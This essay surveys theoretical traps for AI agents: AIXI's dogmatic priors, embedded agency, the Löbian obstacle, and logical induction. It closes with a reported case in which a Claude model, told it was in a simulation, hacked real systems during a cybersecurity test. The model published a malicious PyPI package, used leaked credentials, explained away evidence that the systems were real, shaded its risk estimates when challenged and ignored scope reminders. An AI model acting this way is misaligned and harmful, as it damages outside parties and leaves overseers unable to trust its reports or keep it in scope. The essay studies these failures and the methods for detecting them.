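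The larger worry is that the agent's fear may be justified. Suppose that departing really does bring zero for ever, and that the agent gives this a probability of 99%. Thompson sampling still makes it depart about once in a hundred rounds, and the first departure ruins it. The same procedure would free an agent whose fear was mistaken, but the agent can't tell which case it is in, because its probabilities are the same in both. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent with their guarantee has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure. Once it is caught, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. They can also guarantee that its average loss per step shrinks to zero, but only in an environment where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

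Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of the warning. They consider agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which roughly means that in any computable environment they eventually act as well as possible given the situation they are in by then. Suppose such an agent has tried something *n* times and plans never to try it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt *n* + 1. To be optimal there too, the agent has to try again. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so in any situation that keeps recurring, the agent tries everything infinitely often.

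If the agent keeps trying something that has even a small fixed chance of destroying it each time, its chance of survival shrinks towards zero. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, about 37% of such agents would survive a thousand attempts, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 would survive ten thousand. According to the theorem, the agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues think incapacitation would be a great loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards for ever, but add that the asymptotically optimal agents they review, including Thompson sampling, are destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption.

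One of the three wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out. On this view, an agent that stops exploring because the risk looks too high may be behaving sensibly. That is hard to deny, but such an agent can't tell whether the danger is real or comes from a bad prior.

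Their own proposal is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its actions. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. The agent with the habit would get the missing observation from a mentor who sometimes acted differently. If the mentor had the same habit, the agent wouldn't get that observation, and 0.3 would be enough to satisfy the guarantee.

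Some other methods of safe exploration allow only actions that the agent can probably undo. They don't help against a dogmatic prior, because the agent uses that same prior to judge which actions it can undo.

### An agent outside the world it models

AIXI's second problem, which would remain even with a perfect choice of U, is that it is designed as if it were separate from its world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, so it can alter her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei, including AIXI, "dualistic" and agents like Emmy *embedded*.

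No hypothesis in AIXI's mixture contains AIXI, for two reasons. First, the mixture contains only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable. Second, every program in the mixture takes the agent's actions as input from outside, so it can describe what happens after each action but not what produces the actions. This second reason would also apply to a cut-down version of AIXI that could run on a real computer.

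Yudkowsky concluded that AIXI, and a computable approximation to it, would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". According to the entry *Anvil Problem*, his reason is that they can't conceive of an outside event changing the computation they consist of. This comes from AIXI's formula, which has a "max" at every step up to the last, *m*, so AIXI plans as if it will still be choosing the best action then, whatever happens to the machine it runs on.

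The argument proves less than it seems to, because AIXI can easily represent a world in which the screen goes black after the anvil lands and the reward stays at zero. For the purpose of choosing an action, that is as bad as death. AIXI could also learn that its camera is breakable, just as it learns about any other object. The difficult case is damage that leaves the camera and the reward signal working but makes the agent choose badly, as a drug might. AIXI cannot represent such damage as a change in how it chooses.

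Defenders of AIXI reply that experience could teach it to behave as if it were embedded in its environment. Engineers could interfere with its hardware in small, harmless ways, so that its arm sometimes did something other than what AIXI had chosen. By default AIXI would learn little from this, because it would not treat the odd actions as evidence about how its environment works. But a modified AIXI could recalculate what it should have done at each step and compare that with what it saw its arm do. It could then learn that events inside the metal box containing its hardware affect whether its choices take effect. From this it could easily come to expect that dropping an anvil on the box would permanently stop its choices from taking effect.

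That reply seems fair but incomplete. People got by for a long time while believing that their minds were separate from their bodies, but they also had pain to protect them. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly. The modified AIXI would similarly depend on engineers to arrange the right lessons, and it would need those lessons before it encountered something that could destroy it.

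The agent with the habit and the agent outside its world would need different help. The first already gives the true hypothesis a weight of 1 − *w*, and one observation would make that hypothesis nearly certain. An outsider who could read its probabilities might find the fault by asking what it expects from actions it never takes. The second has no true hypothesis for evidence to support, because of AIXI's dualism. Whatever record the engineers supply, AIXI will favour the programs that best predict it, and all of those programs place the agent outside the world. It might still give sensible answers about untried actions. To find this fault, an outsider has to examine what kinds of hypothesis the agent can form and notice that one is missing, which is difficult for anybody who lacks the same idea.

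On the other hand, a truth that an agent can't express does no harm where a hypothesis it can express gives the same predictions. A missing truth can also leave symptoms. Demski and Garrabrant note that when a Bayesian agent's hypotheses don't include the truth, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or fail to match how often things happen. An agent that keeps to a safe habit shows neither symptom, because its predictions keep coming true.

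### Attempts to put the agent inside

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its own actions as well. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine a version they call joint AIXI, which models actions, observations and rewards as one sequence that a single program might have produced. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

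Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI can fail in an almost trivial environment. The agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the reward is the same digit. For at least one sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the whole run of rewards falls towards zero, even though each reward just copies the action before it. Ordinary AIXI avoids this failure because it takes the actions as given and predicts only the rewards. Joint AIXI has to find programs that account for the actions as well, and no program generates the action sequence used in the proof.

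They note that an adversary chose the actions in the proof and that joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so whether it would behave well in practice is an open question. As a partial fix, they rescale the predictor's probabilities, which can add up to less than 1. This lets the predictor learn any deterministic computable environment.

The problem is harder when two agents try to predict each other. If each simulates the other, the first must simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes. Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. AIXI's beliefs do not meet this condition when the other player is also an AIXI.

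Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described *reflective oracles* in 2015 to solve this problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A normal oracle can't answer questions about programs that consult it, because such a program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in exactly those cases. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is a mistake.

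If AIXI and its environments can all consult the same reflective oracle, AIXI is the same kind of thing as the environments it considers, and its hypotheses can include worlds containing agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They add that an ordinary program whose answers eventually settle down can approximate some reflective oracles, which suggests a way of approximating the agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers players who don't know which game they are in. The serious limitation is that these agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agents would treat improvements to themselves, and the theory offers little direct guidance for an embedded agent that can't work out all the consequences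 of its beliefs.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to build agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe that includes the agent. Such an agent is uncertain about its own future actions and predicts them along with everything else. This changes how it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The embedded agent can represent that its copy will choose as it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

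Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents' predictions converge to the truth about what actually happens, and that their behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be false about anything that nobody tries. For example, an agent may consider it possible that breaking a habit brings zero reward for ever. If it gives that possibility enough weight, it will keep the habit and never test the belief, even if it can also express the truth. This happens whether the agent thinks of itself as inside the world or outside it.

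Self-knowledge can produce a new version of the first trap. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about how much each choice would yield, and takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 yields more. Suppose it proves "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". It then takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that an agent that searches for long enough will find such a proof, so more thinking doesn't prevent the mistake.

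A possible remedy is to have the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, so that it sometimes takes the $10 and sees the result. But even experiments can mislead an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may overlook a theft that comes from a rare random experiment, but won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal. An agent that learned from its one random theft could wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing would be profitable.

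## A proof-based agent that cannot prove itself sound

The agent that took $5 over $10 acted on a valid proof about its own behaviour. Proofs still look like a good way for a machine to check rewrites of its own code, because a bad rewrite might be impossible to undo. Suppose a machine replaces itself only after proving that the new version will do at least as well as the old one. In the simplest designs, it can't approve even a successor that reasons from the same axioms in the same way, because two theorems limit what a system of axioms can prove about itself.

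### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules for deriving other statements from them. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. A statement is *provable* in a system if some proof in that system ends with it. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Two standard formal systems are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

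The logician Kurt Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, which let him turn claims about proofs into claims about numbers. A system that contains arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states his *second incompleteness theorem* roughly as follows: a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

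This limit applies to each system separately. A stronger system can often prove a weaker one consistent, and mathematicians have arguments for the consistency of many systems that they accept as conclusive. A system's proof of its own consistency would also be worth little, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

Martin Löb's theorem, published in 1955, deals with soundness. Call the system F and take any statement A. Löb's theorem is that F proves "if F proves A, then A is true" only when F proves A itself. This is surprising, because the quoted sentence looks like something a sound system should be able to prove about any statement at all. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

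1. Suppose F proves "if F proves A, then A is true".
2. Add to F the axiom that A is false. The enlarged system can now prove that F does not prove A.
3. If F does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to F leads to no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof of A. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
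5. So F together with "A is false" leads to a contradiction, which means that F proves A.

A system can therefore prove that its proofs are reliable only for statements that it can prove anyway, where the reassurance adds nothing.

### Approving a successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work out what this means for a simple kind of agent. The agent has a default action, which might be to do nothing. It also has a clever component, the "suggester", which nobody needs to trust. The suggester may propose another action *a* in response to an observation *o*, but it has to supply a proof, in some formal system T, that

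EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, default action)

where EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

Now let the proposed action be to install a new version of the agent, with the same design and the same system T but perhaps a better suggester. Assume the agent can already prove that the new version's default is at least as good as its own. The rest of the argument for installing it is short:

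1. The new version will either take its default action or take an action that comes with a proof in T.
2. If it takes the default, it does as well as the default.
3. If it takes another action, T proves that this action is at least as good as the default.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so the action really is at least as good.

A person who trusts T will accept all of this. The agent can establish steps 1 to 3 by inspecting its successor's code, but step 4 requires T to prove that its own proofs are reliable, which Löb's theorem rules out. The agent could accept the conclusion without step 4 if it could check the successor's proof, but it doesn't have that proof because the successor hasn't made its observation yet.

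Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", meaning agents whose design repeats from one version to the next, like tiles across a floor. They thought that a useful theory had to allow for the agent's ignorance of what its successor would do, a requirement they called the Vingean principle. An agent that could predict every choice of its successor would have little reason to build one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) also describes this requirement.

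Adding step 4 to T as an axiom would make T inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem, because T would then include trust in itself. One consequence, by Löb's theorem, is that T would prove that every action open to the successor was at least as good as the default. The agent would then approve anything its suggester proposed.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a similar design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it proves that rewriting is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it meets the same obstacle and a second, stranger one. The machine can't prove that its own system is consistent, so it can't rule out that the unchanged machine is inconsistent. An inconsistent machine might approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The Gödel machine therefore can't prove that any change would be strictly better than no change.

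### Weaker successors and endless delay

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a simple way round the obstacle in their draft. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the principle that whatever ZFC proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the principle that whatever T₆ proves is true. After seven such rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't use the argument again.

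Starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million rewrites, but in Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor. An agent that relies on this argument therefore moves down a level at every step, even when it doesn't rewrite itself. Each version also has weaker axioms than the one before, although the rewrites are meant to improve the agent.

Other workarounds risk what Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses the button.

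Unlike the agent that can't approve its successor, this one has a false belief, which is that the button will eventually get pressed. It is also trapped, because no observation refutes that belief and, given more time, the agent only repeats the same argument. An outsider who saw it idle for a few thousand steps would have good reason to suspect a fault. A deadline would fix the problem, because the version that reached the last step would have no successor to rely on. A preference for pressing the button earlier would also fix it, because waiting would then be worse than pressing it now.

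An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that its later versions will be right, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox, and that any solution to the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. This is hard. Christiano and others tried to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, but Fallenstein showed that their system was open to almost the same paradox.

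A more promising result, also by Fallenstein, is an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each one trusts the next, but only on statements that a finite check could refute if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" could be such a statement, because if it is false, the world has been destroyed by some definite step. "The button gets pressed at some point" is not, because however long the agent waits, the button could still be pressed later. An agent using these systems can justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares adapt the idea to agents that give rewards less weight the more distant they are, but they describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

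They model agents that reason about the physical world in formal logic. They admit this is unrealistic, but argue that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it whenever it needed very high confidence in a new version.

### Self-trust with probabilities

People rely on their future judgement without proving that it is sound. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) found a mathematical version of this reliance for a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. Such a reasoner might know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π but not know what the digit is, because it hasn't done the computation. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of uncertainty because it requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of every logical consequence as of the premises.

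Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems day by day, while traders, each a strategy that an efficient program can compute, buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept underpricing statements that fit some recognizable pattern, a trader could exploit this by repeatedly buying them, so the reasoner's prices must eventually reflect the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard.

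Many properties follow, including a theorem about self-trust. Very roughly, for a statement φ and a probability p,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

A logical inductor that now gives φ a low probability will still give it a probability of at least about 95% on the assumption that its own later probability for φ is above 95%. It treats that later confidence as well founded, even though it can't yet identify the reasons for it.

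This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. A logical inductor that reasons in Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no proof up to a given length reaches a contradiction, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function. But the probability it assigns to Peano arithmetic being consistent stays strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit. It also learns to distrust inconsistent systems, sometimes long before deduction could reach the contradiction.

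Sentences about the reasoner itself would also cause trouble if it had to answer yes or no. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when the reasoner's probability for it on a given day is below 80%. If the reasoner were certain either way, it would be wrong. Given one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor settles on probabilities so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

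These theorems describe the reasoner's behavior as the number of days grows without limit, and guarantee very little about any particular day. It is hard to know whether the reasoner has learned the pattern relevant to a single statement by a given day, as Garrabrant and colleagues say of its beliefs about itself. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. It could give "2 + 2 = 5" a probability of 99% every day for the first million days and still satisfy the definition, because traders could make only a limited profit from that mistake, so the theorems would not protect someone using it on day 500,000. Garrabrant and colleagues say that convergence is poor, and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

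Also, a logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions, so the theorem about self-trust doesn't settle whether an agent should install a successor. Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions by maximizing expected utility. They say one version of an agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, so there is more hope of proving such trust for these agents.

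In one result by Demski and colleagues, an agent that picks each action separately never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that the agent's rewards depend on its behaviour and not on how its code produces that behaviour. It also assumes that the agent's choices don't work against each other, which can happen in a simple game. The agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does best to choose red now, so it may miss the $10. Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying to assume that such problems don't arise, because the agent then trusts itself only on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They then look for weaker assumptions,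 and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same kind of self-reference to compare AI systems with the people who rely on them. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
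- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at *human level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can have all three. Take an AI system A that judges whether computer programs always halt, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always finishes. Someone then writes a program, G, that does the following:

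1. G asks A whether G always halts.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.

If A answered yes, it would be wrong, so an accurate A never answers yes, and G always halts. A person who trusts A can work this out quickly, but A can't give the answer. The full proof also covers systems that sometimes run forever and systems that answer partly at random. In that version, G checks a written record of what A is supposed to have done instead of running A.

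Setting time limits doesn't remove the problem. For any number of steps *t*, there is a program that doesn't halt within *t* steps, and a person who trusts A can give a short proof of this. If A runs for slightly fewer than *t* steps, it has to answer "don't know". Letting A give probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the truth doesn't help either. Some program then provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but A still has to abstain.

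Panigrahy and Sharan present this as a worst-case result and acknowledge that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Engineers could train a new system that handles G correctly, but someone could then write a new program that consults that system. Panigrahy and Sharan don't argue that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distinguish their result from the older argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that Gödel's theorem shows that no machine can match the human mind.

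The comparison with humans is the weakest part of the paper's framing. The person who solves the puzzle has an advantage over A only because G consults A instead. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could use the same argument to get the right answer. And a program that asked a mathematician whether it would halt, then did the opposite, would put the mathematician in A's position. The human proof also depends on A being accurate. If A is inaccurate and answers yes, G runs forever and everybody who trusted A is wrong. A is right to say "don't know" about G, because any other answer would be wrong.

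### Missing proofs and false axioms

An agent stopped by the Löbian obstacle lacks a proof of its own soundness, and may pass up good improvements as a result. This is different from having an undetected error. Reflection can reveal the limit, since a system with enough arithmetic can prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

The theorems also limit only what follows from a given set of axioms, so they don't stop anybody from changing the axioms. An agent that acts only on proofs won't adopt a new axiom by itself, but its engineers could add one, or let the agent accept axioms on other kinds of evidence. Mathematicians do something similar when they trust ZFC partly because long use has produced no contradiction. Today's self-modifying coding agents don't require proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports that such agents favour modified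 versions of themselves that score well on software benchmarks, but that a version's score can be a poor guide to how well it will go on improving itself. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from approving a successor by its score, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the successor is sound.

Gödel's theorem allows an agent to be consistent and badly wrong. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that it is inconsistent, because a contradiction would amount to a proof in Peano arithmetic of its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. An agent with these axioms believes that 0 = 1 can be derived from the ordinary rules of arithmetic. It could check the first billion possible proofs, find that none works, and conclude that the right one must be longer. Anyone who trusts ordinary arithmetic can see the mistake, and deleting one axiom would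 remove it, but the agent could keep checking forever without finding a reason to delete that axiom.

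## A Claude model that kept insisting it was in a simulation

If an agent reasoned from a list of axioms, an engineer could correct a false one by deleting it. A language model has no such list, and its premises about its situation come partly from the text it is given. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models began cybersecurity tests with a false statement in their instructions. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept calling its surroundings simulated while taking more than a thousand actions on the real internet.

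The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models got into outsiders' systems as a result. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

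Mythos 5 reached the real internet at its 30th action. By about the 67th, it was ready to commit to publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This took over a thousand more actions, because the model needed an email account and, for a time, looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

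### How the model read its evidence

Mythos 5 considered that the internet might be real. At action 81 it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It next reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, gives the model's two reasons. The model didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, though the certificates were genuine, and the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct.

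After that, the model treated almost nothing as evidence against its premise. When it found that several real domains worked, it called them a "very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. A good enough imitation of the internet would do anything the real one would, so neither observation could rule out a simulation. Hare's lunatic explains away friendly dons in the same way.

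To measure this, Anthropic's researchers showed each output from the run to a separate instance of the same model, Mythos 5, without any of the earlier text, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The separate instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the run itself, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in three cases, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27%.

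The comparison is a little unfair to the model in the run. Nobody asked it to classify each output, and it had read in its prompt that it had no internet access, so it had reason to be slow to conclude otherwise. Such exercises also often include realistic details, as Anthropic points out, so a realistic target proves little by itself. But these points could at best make a realistic output neutral evidence about whether the model was in a simulation. To keep believing that it was, the model had to suppose that somebody had imitated a large part of the internet for one exercise, which became less plausible with every further service that worked.

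### Asking the model

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real effect. The share was around 60% until action 170 and about 15% by action 250. It was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400, even though the model had by then seen far more evidence that the danger was real.

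The two sharpest changes late in the run followed *compaction*, a step in which software replaces the earlier text with a summary so that a model can work for longer than its memory for text would allow. After the first compaction, at about action 870, acknowledgements fell to almost nothing. After the second, at about action 1,690, they jumped to about 40% and settled near 30%. The model's weights did not change, so something in the text must have sustained the denial, and a summary could evidently strengthen or weaken it.

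When the model admitted a small chance of harm, such as 10%, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, the questioner pointed out that the model had put the chance of a real target at 5% and had also said it would not take this step against a real one. The model replied that the 5% was a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less. It had seen no new evidence between the two answers, and the lower figure only made its behaviour easier to defend.

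Two smaller effects suggest the same thing. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers right after a dangerous action and 17% of answers after other actions, though this difference is only weak evidence. Describing the question as a private note that operators would not read raised the acknowledgement rate from 13% to 27%.

Follow-up questions are a crude way to learn what a model believes. A general question such as "What's going on?" often drew a different answer than a direct question about the internet did, and every answer came from the system whose honesty was in doubt. Anthropic concludes that when the model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them cannot be an honest report of its beliefs, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

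### Changing the evidence

*Resampling* depends less on what a model says about itself. Researchers cut a transcript, edit the text before the cut, run the model from there many times and count how often it takes each action. Anthropic did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was only investigating the systems it could reach, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the plan.

After signs of a real connection, such as certificate details, were added at action 67, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. With or without them, it acted outside its sandbox (the sealed area meant for the test) in about 45% of runs. Signs of a fake internet made no clear difference to its actions either. In one run the model wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

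The model changed course only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers added a line to the latest output identifying the host as live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Another experiment inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped at once, by how many of its own turns came between the reminder and the next action.

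| Turns since the reminder | Share of runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder did not mention whether the internet was real, so the model could stop without giving up the premise that it was in a simulation. It began ignoring the reminder after three turns of its own work, without needing an argument against it. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also contributed to the model's biased reading of evidence, and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely.

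These experiments have three weaknesses. The resampled model starts with its earlier misconduct in its context, which may encourage more. In the longer runs, another Claude model invents the responses of outside systems, and these may not be convincing. Language models classified the results, so Anthropic is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### Reading the activations

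Anthropic also looked for signs that the network's internal activations were inconsistent with its words. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, even though the sentences themselves expressed no doubt.

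The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in a paragraph of text. The model explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of them the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The model called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers, and for 103 of those the autoencoder repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalisation, including "building a justification for continuing".

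This is weak evidence, as Anthropic acknowledges. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions. The description may also only restate the text, because a model writing an argument for continuing is building a justification for continuing whether or not it believes the argument. Most of the activations showed no such conflict. The results matter mainly because they agree with the model's shifting answers.

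### Sincere belief, rationalisation or indifference

In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' account, saying that they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs a model during a test. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic faulted the models themselves for motivated reasoning and for being willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It left open whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. The September assessment calls the motivated reasoning *biased reasoning*, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in favour of what it is already doing. It also concedes that Anthropic "should have avoided making such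 strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude had said.

Mythos 5 may still have sincerely held a false belief. Its prompt gave it the premise, it repeated that premise over hundreds of actions, it never tried to hide what it was doing, and it abandoned its original route when told plainly that the host was real. But a sincere mistake doesn't explain why the model wrote in 88% of runs that the internet might be real and still acted just as often as before.

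Rationalisation explains more of the results. On this reading, the model's drive to finish the task determined its conclusion, and it came up with reasons afterwards. That would explain why it gave a lower probability when challenged and was more candid in a supposedly private note. Rationalisation doesn't require conscious lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

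Or perhaps the model didn't care whether its premise was true. Five times in its reasoning, it responded to a sign that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way, and it never ran a systematic test. But it wasn't considering anything harmful at any of those five points, and a model that didn't care at all would have ignored the unambiguous line too.

These readings may fit different parts of the run. Early on, the model acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems and carried on, which looks like recklessness and doesn't require a false belief. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged that possibility, and its context held hundreds of its own statements that everything was simulated. A language model reasons from its earlier text, so an excuse written at action 82 could have become a premise by action 1,400. No experiment tested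 this sequence directly, but it would explain why the denial was so strong late in the run and why a compaction could weaken it.

Whether Mythos 5 was trapped depends on which reading is right, since a trapped system has to believe its error. If Mythos 5 did believe its error by the later stages, the case fits well, because more evidence and time made its answers worse. The trap would then have been in the context, not the weights, since the same weights produced correct judgments about most of the evidence when it was presented without the history.

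### A model that tested its premise

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, ran the tests that Mythos 5 neglected. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model found the internet while looking for it. The model used about 50,000 tokens (short fragments of text) considering whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Some of the evidence supported this conclusion. A well-known public file store was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast.

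The table compares how the two models labelled their evidence. The research model's figures cover only its period of deliberation, while Mythos 5's cover its whole run, so comparisons between the columns are less precise than comparisons within each column.

| Judgement of the evidence | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate instances called it real | 79% | 66% |
| The model in the run called it real | 1% | 31% |
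| The model in the run called it simulated | 72% | 38% |
| The model in the run called it ambiguous | no such category | 24% |
| The model in the run took no position | 27% | 7% |

When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original error wasn't bad luck. Testing a premise doesn't help if the tester interprets the results unfairly.

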